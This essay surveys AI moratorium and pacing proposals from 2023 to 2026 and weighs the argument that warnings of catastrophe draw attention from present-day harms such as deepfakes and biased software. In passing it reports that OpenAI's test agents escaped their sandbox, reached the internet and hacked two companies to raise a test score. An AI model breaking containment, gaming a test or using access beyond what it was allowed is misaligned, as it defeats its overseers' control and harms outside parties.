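# Broad AI moratoriums and whether they crowd out action on present-day AI harms

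## What moratorium proposals ask for and what the dispute is about

An AI moratorium halts the development of artificial intelligence, or its use for some purpose, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Campaigners have called for one on advanced AI since 2023. In 2026, a moratorium bill reached the US Congress, and the heads of several leading AI companies began to argue for slowing development but not stopping it.

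Some critics of these proposals worry less about the halt itself than about the talk around it. They make the distraction argument, which is that concern with future AI catastrophes draws attention, laws and money away from people whom AI is harming now. Some opponents of this argument say that governments can deal with both problems at once. Others say that a halt deserves priority because so much more is at stake, and still others say that a moratorium would itself help people harmed today.

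### Broad moratoriums, narrow moratoriums and pacing

A broad moratorium temporarily or conditionally halts a whole class of AI development, or the computing power behind it, regardless of use. One example is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill aimed at the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. A narrow moratorium halts one use of AI, such as facial recognition by the police. A pacing proposal would slow the development of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) through tests, waiting periods or coordination, without a general halt.

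Narrow limits apply to how a system is used, and its capability may not matter at all. A police force can misidentify a suspect with ten-year-old software. Companies sometimes impose such limits themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to supply its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their employers to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute was about permitted uses, and the companies kept building stronger models throughout.

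In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant nearly the opposite. A 2025 Republican proposal would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years while developers carried on as before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", as CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Reported support for an "AI moratorium" can therefore mean support for either much less regulation or much more.

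### Present-day harms and catastrophic risk

Present-day harms are those that AI systems already in use are causing. A teenager uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude image and sends it round the school. A swindler clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother, saying he is in jail and needs bail money. Hiring software scores applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from another. A companion chatbot talks for weeks with a suicidal child and never directs the child to help. Each case has an identifiable victim, and the system involved may be cheap, old and much less advanced than frontier models.

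Catastrophic risk is the risk of AI causing death or disruption on a very large scale, and people who worry about it usually have two routes in mind. One is misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives the example of a model built to generate therapeutic drugs, which researchers showed in 2022 could generate novel biochemical weapons instead. The other is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. A small instance came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out of the sealed environment where it was testing them, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum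 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The case for alarm rests on extrapolation. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of agents with the same disposition and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. State legislators who had written AI safety laws took a similar view of the year's incidents. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called recent models' behavior a "warning shot" and said that essential systems were at risk if researchers could not reliably keep models from going rogue.

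Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A botnet that wrecked the world's payment systems would be catastrophic but not existential. People often fail to distinguish the two in public argument, but someone who doubts the risk of extinction may still take the risk of a large cyberattack seriously.

Some problems are both present and future. In testimony to the US Senate, Amodei (2023) separated short-term risks from the threat that a sufficiently powerful AI might pose to humanity as a whole, then noted that effects on employment don't fit neatly into one category. Some people have already lost work to AI, while forecasts of mass unemployment are about future systems. Anyone who counts hearings or news stories to see which kind of risk gets more attention has to decide how to classify those about jobs,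 and that decision can change the result.

### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the first of the well-known proposals in March 2023. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and it takes enormous computing power for the largest models. The proposal called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing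 shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

"More powerful than GPT-4" is a loose threshold. The Future of Life Institute suggested a workable version, a limit on the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers then regarded as a good proxy for a model's power. It said the pause would affect only the very small pool of developers able to train models of that size. AI research in general would continue, as would the use of systems already on the market, including chatbots and image generators.

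The signatories asked not only for the pause but also for several measures that bear directly on present-day harms: watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, liability for harm that AI causes, a system of audits, and new regulators. More than 31,000 people signed. No leading laboratory paused, and critics who study present-day harms objected within days.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement that went further. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it, according to the statement as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers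 and artists call for a prohibition*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed the contrast with the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

The statement has no end date and doesn't specify who would judge whether the two conditions hold. Because both must hold, agreement among scientists would not be enough to lift the ban if the public still said no. Such a ban is formally conditional but could easily turn out to be permanent. But it covers a kind of system that its supporters want nobody to build, and it puts no explicit limit on the models that companies sell today. A one-sentence statement can't settle how regulators would recognize that a training run was heading for superintelligence, or at what point they would stop it.

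Its supporters were an unusual mixture. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Susan Rice and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures early on, and the count later passed 134,000. The institute's announcement also gave a range of concerns, starting with economic displacement and disempowerment, then civil liberties, dignity and national security, and finally human extinction.

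Employees of the leading AI companies published the next text, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprinted it with 1,224 signatures. According to the letter, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories argue that society might then need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that there is no way yet to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

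This letter asks for the means to slow AI development but does not call for anyone to use them now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) likewise described tools for use only if a slowdown became necessary. Because the request was limited, people with quite different aims could sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one rough count using staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories were about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of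 Google DeepMind's.

Amodei, who had signed, went further in September 2026. In the first of two essays, he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because of the agents' escape and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing part of the work of building the next AI. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

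Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough to align their models (to make them behave as their developers intend) and put safeguards in place, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers could learn little from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that the models of 2026 do misbehave in ways worth studying, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

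Several members of Congress found this too weak. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a pause on self-improving AI together with civil and criminal liability for what AI systems do, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broad moratorium, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI systems short of that until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, such systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree on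 much milder rules.

The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to the sponsors' announcement, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition covers any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains and any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A system could count as superintelligent under the second clause even if it were worse than people at many things.

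Amodei's second essay, of November 30, rejects that approach outright. Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His grounds were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he added, it would stop. What he proposed was a law for companies at or near the frontier, resting on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out point by point for Japanese readers:

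- Companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
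- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait some 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of those that fell short.

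Anthropic also acted on its own. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027 and began trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period.

These blocking powers bring Amodei's plan closer to a moratorium than he makes it sound. Apart from the wait, his plan lets a company continue unless an authority finds grounds to stop it, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill makes a company stop until the government is satisfied. Which default is safer depends largely on whether testers can recognize a dangerous model in time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, think they can't, and that case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

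Amodei's three grounds also differ in which pauses they count against. The fear that authoritarian states would get there first counts against a pause by American companies alone, but has little force against one that China joined. His other two grounds would apply to both. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pressed him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

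### What crowding out means

The distraction argument is that attention to one problem crowds out another, meaning that it reduces the amount of attention, lawmaking or money the other problem gets. People often argue about this in terms of shares, but a problem's share can fall even when the amount it gets does not.

A hypothetical legislative committee spends 40 hours a year on AI, all on present-day harms, and would continue to do so if nothing changed. After hearing warnings of catastrophe, its members decide to split their AI time evenly between catastrophic risks and present-day harms. If the new interest raises AI time to 90 hours, present-day harms get 45, five more than before. If AI time grows only to 60 hours, they get 30, ten fewer than before. The share spent on present-day harms falls from all to half in both cases, but only the second is crowding out, because the hours spent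 on them fall.

Nobody can observe what a real committee would have done "if nothing changed." Its hours on deepfakes might fall because the one member who cared about them lost an election, in which case the warnings displaced nothing. Crowding out can also happen while hours rise. If a run of school deepfake cases would by itself have pushed the committee to 60 hours on present-day harms, a rise to only 45 would be a loss of 15. A before-and-after count is some evidence about crowding out, but a comparison with similar committees that heard no such warnings would be better.

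Moratorium proposals could draw four things away from present-day AI harms: public concern, news coverage, lawmaking capacity, and money or expertise. Public concern is how much people worry about a problem, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments. Lawmaking capacity is the hearings, staff time and votes that decide whether a problem gets onto the policy agenda, the limited set of problems that lawmakers and officials are actively working on. Money and expertise include grants and the working hours of people who understand AI systems.

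The answer need not be the same for all four. A committee has a limited number of days, and an engineer who spends the year testing models for bioweapons knowledge is not spending it on hiring software. Worry has no such obvious limit, since a person who starts to fear rogue AI can still fear voice-cloning scams as much as before. Money and expertise can also grow over a few years if a new cause attracts donors and students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A finding that the public can hold both concerns at once would therefore not show whether a legislature can act on both in one session.

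A campaign for a moratorium might displace action on present-day harms, but so might warnings of catastrophe in general, many of which come from people like Amodei who oppose a moratorium. A moratorium in force might also do so, if enforcing it took up the regulators who would otherwise pursue fraud and discrimination. Most of the available evidence concerns warnings in general, so it applies to moratorium campaigns only to the extent that those campaigns affect the public and lawmakers in the same way.

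## The case that moratorium campaigns draw attention away from present-day harms

The critics who made the distraction argument most forcefully in 2023 had already spent years studying what AI systems did to workers, migrants, artists and people the systems misjudged. They objected mainly to the pause letter's account of AI's dangers, and less to the six-month pause it asked for.

### Replies to the pause letter

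The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded within three days in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. But in their view, "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations and turned the discussion toward imagined digital minds.

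The four named three harms already under way. Companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to build products that enrich a handful of firms. Synthetic media reproduces old forms of oppression and makes it harder to know what is true. Power is becoming concentrated among a few people, which worsens inequality. The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when media is synthetic, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output.

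Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was overstated. *Future Shock*, a scholarly account of the exchange, quotes the letter's list of measures to show that the signatories had asked for liability, which would cover some of the harms the four had in mind. But the letter did not mention what companies pay their data workers or whose work they train their models on. The complaint is stronger if it is about emphasis, since the signatories led with the pause and left the other measures for the end. Mitchell made the moral argument to Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

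Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said that the letter's focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from regulation and enforcement that people already needed. Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, many creative workers might lose their jobs, and companies were overstating what their products could do. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had warned AI companies about false claims the month before. The scarce resource in this argument is enforcement capacity, because officials already have legal powers but can bring only a limited number of cases.

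The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote a more detailed reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, effects on labor and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they objected that the letter gave a speculative version of each and passed over the version that was already hurting people.

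The signatories had asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that the hard part of a disinformation campaign had always been spreading false stories, not producing them. Language models capable of writing such stories had been freely available for some time, but the two had seen no prominent use of them for disinformation. They had instead seen people trust automated systems too much. CNET, a technology news site, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Nobody at CNET meant to deceive readers, so a policy aimed at propagandists would not have addressed the problem. The fear of propagandists also gave companies an excuse for secrecy, and OpenAI had used it to explain why it disclosed so little about GPT-4.

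The letter asked whether we should automate away all the jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this question took OpenAI's advertising at face value. They argued that exams written for humans, such as the bar exam GPT-4 had done well on, reveal little about how useful a model is at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the powers of the technology it condemns. They saw the present harm as a shift of power from workers to companies. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without crediting or paying them, and the workers who filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Among other remedies, they suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

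On safety, the signatories worried that nonhuman minds might one day outnumber and replace us. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that somebody should think about the long term, but wrote that these concerns had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from more pressing dangers, including ordinary security flaws. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market with cleverly worded requests. If companies gave even existing models access to email and other software, hackers could use them to steal personal data, shut down other systems, or release self-spreading worms.

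The three contrasts have not held up equally well. The doubts about what models could do concerned the models of early 2023. The hacks by OpenAI's escaped agents in the summer of 2026 were both a security failure and a loss of control, so the line between the "real" and the "speculative" safety problem no longer falls where Kapoor and Narayanan drew it. Their own views have also shifted. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), published in the same newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, they called Amodei's warning that agents might take over the internet somewhat hyperbolic but worth studying. They still thought that warnings of extinction were sincere, wrong and bad for AI safety. The contrast on labor has held up better, because an artist's claim to payment does not depend on how capable the model later becomes.

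The 2023 essay gives no figures to support the claim about attention and resources. Its examples show that the present-day harms existed, but not that anyone stopped working on them because of talk about extinction.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the same case that spring, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about AI's dangers. They warned against "sci-fi dressed up as science" and urged people to attend to the problems of today. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that doomsday talk does damage in two ways. Such talk makes AI look all-powerful, so nations compete to have it, and that competition attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The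 editorial closed by dismissing "fearmongering narratives" as unconstructive, in lines that Price and Connelly (2023) quoted in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

*Nature*'s point about who dominates the conversation is a distraction argument, because the people whom reporters and lawmakers consult affect which problems they hear about. Its point about competition between nations is more of a separate objection. If fear of powerful AI sets off an arms race, people are worse off even if lawmakers give present-day harms as much time as before. An arms race would also be an odd result for a moratorium campaign, which aims to end the race.

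### How a dramatic threat could displace a familiar one

Suppose that a legislative committee has room for one AI hearing before the summer. It could hold the hearing on hiring software that marks down applicants from some ethnic groups, but researchers described that problem years ago, so it isn't news. Or it could invite a scientist who says that AI may kill everyone. Although nobody has decided that discrimination doesn't matter, the committee picks the scientist because reporters will cover that hearing and put committee members on the evening news. Its staff spend the spring reading about runaway AI. In the autumn, constituents who watched the hearing write in about it, which makes a second hearing on the subject more likely than a first one on hiring.

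One researcher whose work the pause letter had cited complained that important risks short of extinction do not get "Hollywood-level attention", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Numerical forecasts of extinction can make headlines on their own. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz pointed out how far such estimates diverge. One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a study of 89 forecasters with good records and other experts gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by the end of this century. The periods and outcomes differ, but Véliz concluded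 that "we are clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from the numbers. She thought such forecasts did more harm than good, mainly because people pay so much attention to them.

The best example of a dramatic claim drawing more attention than a mundane one comes from that month. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill us all by the end of the decade. His story was covered around the world, while the hacks that AI agents had actually carried out over the summer made only a few headlines. In their essay on the safety movement in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the difference in attention was orders of magnitude. They explained that hacks are in the news every day and that these had done no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction is visceral.

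That is how two close observers saw the coverage, and it supports only part of the argument. The hacks got little coverage before Coxon resigned, so he can't have caused that neglect. A vivid claim may get far more attention than a dull one without reducing the attention the dull one gets. The neglected story was also about frontier AI agents, so it doesn't show that coverage of deepfakes or biased software suffered too.

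Reporters' choice of experts may matter as much as their choice of stories. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that journalists had so seldom asked what Coxon and Hubinger based their claims on. He quoted Bender on how "expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists believe people from the industry uncritically, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, while outside critics are cast as sceptics or left out. If so, people who know how a welfare agency's software fails will rarely be interviewed about AI.

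Researchers may have the same blind spot. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in a keynote speech that they were having the wrong nightmares about AI. An audience member objected that everyone already knew about the immediate risks she had raised, such as chatbot addiction. "I don't really see these discussions," Tufekci replied, as quoted in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*. She kept seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction. As the objection illustrates, people can consider a problem too familiar to discuss long before anyone has solved it.

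### How talk of independent machines changes the remedy

Another part of the argument concerns responsibility and does not depend on attention being limited. In the DAIR statement, Gebru and her co-authors wrote that language which makes AI sound like a sentient being "misattributes agency". They argued that the people who build the systems are accountable, not the systems themselves. Gebru made the point again in May 2023, in remarks that Pringle (2023) reported in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*.

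The effect comes from how people describe an event. For example, a company might buy screening software, never test it, and turn away qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. People who say that the AI discriminated will ask what is wrong with it and how engineers could fix it. They will turn to a lawyer only if they say that the company discriminated, because then they will ask whether it broke the law and what it owes the applicants.

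Someone who thinks of AI as a mind that may escape will look for ways to contain it, such as a halt to training, secrecy about how models work, or research on making models obey, while someone who thinks of it as a product will look to disclosure rules, liability, labor law and consumer protection. Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the pause letter for its "containment mindset", borrowed from policy on nuclear weapons and human cloning, and proposed product safety law instead, with different rules for search engines, personal assistants and medical tools. They also thought containment would make present-day harms worse, because companies that restrict access to their models in the name of safety shut out the academics who would find the security flaws.

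The word "AI" itself may help draw attention away from present-day harms. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text. Scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines also draw on what their audiences know from science fiction. A halt on "AI" sounds like one remedy for one danger, whereas listing the products individually suggests that each needs its own rule, and perhaps its own regulator.

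Most accounts of the escape of OpenAI's agents focused on the agents. In October 2026, Boyan Milanov, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, instead attributed rogue behavior by AI models to AI companies' failure to follow standard cybersecurity practice, and he held the companies responsible. An incident described that way calls for an inspection, a fine, and damages for anyone hurt, as a leak at a chemical plant would.

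However, talk of dangerous machines does not have to absolve people of responsibility. A moratorium is an order to companies, and both Khanna and the signatories of the pause letter wanted liability alongside it. A critic can still answer that most of this blame is for disasters that haven't happened yet, and that none of it raises wages for content moderators in Kenya or elsewhere. But that objection is about which harms people are blamed for, so the claim that frightening language removes blame altogether looks too strong.

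### The argument in autumn 2026

The argument became prominent again after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing. In 2023, critics had mainly directed it at a nonprofit's letter. Now the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were talking about slowing down, and critics found it easier to see this as a way to divert attention from present-day harms.

Gebru made that case in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that the industry's leaders were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the discussion ought to be about faulty and unreliable ones, and that they were lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. This adds the charge that companies promote fear for gain, but the distraction argument doesn't depend on it, because sincere warnings could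 also crowd out other concerns.

The harms on the critics' lists had also changed. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru now stressed the environmental harm from data centers. In September, Lennard (2026) had argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages us to ignore data centers and "AI war machines". Data centers are a poor example of a neglected subject, though. The AI Now Institute's press page for October and November 2026 lists coverage of New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's support for expanding a data center moratorium, and of midterm voters turning against data centers. The issue drew this attention in the months when talk of extinction was loudest, though it might have drawn even more without that talk.

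Abuse of women is a stronger candidate for a present-day harm that loses attention. Janine Deselaers and Janet Heard of Stellenbosch University wrote in South Africa's Daily Maverick in November that panic about rogue AI "may be a distraction" from this abuse, and said the industry's founders had fostered that panic. Software can now make a sexual image of someone from a single photograph. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes, and 96 percent of those they analyzed targeted identifiable women. In a UN Women survey of women journalists, activists and human rights defenders, 70 percent had experienced online violence and nearly one in four had faced abuse that involved AI. Some women respond by censoring themselves or withdrawing from public life. Harassment campaigns that once needed many people can now run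 at a volume and persistence that used to be impossible or very expensive.

Deselaers and Heard rejected an "abstract slowdown" and asked why the people most affected "are still being asked to wait". They wanted regulators to audit recommendation algorithms and cut off the revenue that platforms earn from misogynistic content. Their figures are strong evidence that the harm is large. But they said only that moratorium campaigns "may" draw attention away from it, and they named no bill or investigation that stalled because officials were busy with rogue AI. They attributed the lack of action to the profit platforms make from the engagement that such content brings.

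Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in September that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and that predictions of extinction were not, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026). Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same article that loose reasoning is fine for a conversation, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. In November, WIRED asked ten experts, including Khlaaf, about AI's real dangers. She named the use of AI models to operate nuclear systems, where an unreliable program could cause catastrophic failures, as Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reported. She added that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while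 concrete technical dangers call for rigorous assessment.

A nuclear accident is a possible future catastrophe, so Khlaaf is clearly not asking for attention to present-day harms alone. She separates dangers that engineers can assess with established methods from those they can't. This makes her argument harder to dismiss as a lack of imagination about the future, but it also does less for the victims of deepfakes and biased software, because some of the attention it frees would go to nuclear safety.

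Not all critics dismiss long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts them as serious and objects only to the "outsized attention" that AGI (a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks) and superintelligence receive while existing models already need governing. By contrast, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is not a credible risk, asked in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* (2026) why people were "so centered on this one future event". Marcus claims in the subtitle of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. Calling the attention outsized requires some idea of how much is appropriate, and Marcus's claim requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

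### Four premises

Put as a chain of reasoning, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Moratorium campaigns raise attention to future catastrophe.
2. That attention uses up a fixed supply of something, such as news space, lawmakers' time or money.
3. Without the campaigns, what they used up would have gone to present-day harms.
4. It would then have produced remedies for the people harmed.

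All four claims are empirical. None depends on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a person who expects one could accept all four and still want a moratorium because the stakes of a catastrophe are higher. Evidence for the claims can show that present-day victims lose something, but whether that loss is worth bearing is a question of values.

Counts of news stories and hearings could test whether moratorium campaigns raise attention to catastrophe. They would refute the claim if they did not increase after a campaign began, or if the increase had started earlier for another reason. Autumn 2026 is hard to interpret because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the Sanders–Casar bill came within weeks of one another, and a resignation is not a moratorium campaign. The resignation made more of an impression than years of earlier warnings. Ball noted that Coxon's claims were not new, since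 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the danger in a 2014 book and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had done so again in 2025.

The supply of hearing days and agency staff is more plausibly fixed than the supply of public concern. But an agency that hired new staff to work on catastrophic risk and still brought as many fraud cases as before would be a counterexample. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem, although many express concern when asked about it directly. Because that share is so small, concern about extinction and concern about deepfakes could both multiply at the expense of other subjects. Experiments at the University of Zurich have tested whether one concern reduces the other.

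The hardest claim to check is that the time and money spent on moratoriums would otherwise have gone to present-day harms. A committee that skips a hearing on extinction may hold one on farm subsidies instead of one on discrimination by AI. Present-day harms also compete for attention with AI topics other than catastrophe. In a CNN interview around the start of December, summarized in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* (2026), Gebru complained that talk of future autonomous machines and of geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination and opaque decisions. If legislators would have turned to rivalry with China anyway, ending the moratorium campaigns would not help people harmed by AI today. The claim would be weaker if legislatures that heard few warnings of catastrophe passed no more laws on present-day harms than similar legislatures that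 heard many.

There is at least one documented case of experts shifting their attention away from present-day harms, and it involves two advocates of this argument. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they would write less about AI's present-day effects and more about its medium-term future. An essay of theirs on that future had become the most influential work either had done. They went on to found a research organization whose subjects include the prospect of self-improving AI (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). No moratorium campaign caused this shift, and they made it to offer a more sober view of the future. Still, time they had spent on present-day harms now goes to work on AI's future, because that subject drew the readers.

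Even if time and money did go back to present-day harms, remedies might not follow. Harms that had lawmakers' full attention for years and still went unremedied would be evidence against the premise that attention brings remedies. Kapoor and Narayanan came close to conceding this point in 2023, when they wrote that the political will was lacking even to consider options like taxing AI companies to benefit artists. Their later essay includes a discouraging comparison with pandemic preparedness. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least eleven high-level panels recommended ways to prepare for the next one, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Even after Covid, which had the whole world's attention, governments supplied only a fraction of the money needed. If platforms make money from abusive images, as Deselaers and Heard argue, they will still have a reason to lobby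 against remedies after the talk of extinction dies down.

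## The case that a halt on development is the wrong tool for present-day harms

Critics of a broad moratorium object that a halt on training new models does nothing about the models people already use. An app that turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, for example, would work just as well after the halt began. This objection would apply even if lawmakers had unlimited time for AI.

In response to Amodei's call for a slowdown, Sara Hooker told NDTV that AI is already on people's phones and that very capable models would stay in circulation even if development stopped. She called a slowdown "largely a cosmetic statement" because it would not change how people use the technology. A pause on training would not withdraw existing models. A government could order a company to withdraw models that run on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of models that people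 have downloaded.

Supporters of a moratorium can reply that they never offered a pause as a remedy for these harms, and that the 2023 letter also included requests for other measures. This is a fair answer to the charge that they promised too much, but in giving it they concede that people harmed today need other rules as well. Supporters can also reply that some harms grow as models become more capable, so a pause could stop those harms from getting worse even if it can't undo them. This second reply is stronger for some harms than for others.

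### Six harms and a training pause

The table compares six harms. A training pause here means a halt on training models more capable than today's, while companies go on selling and adjusting the ones they have.

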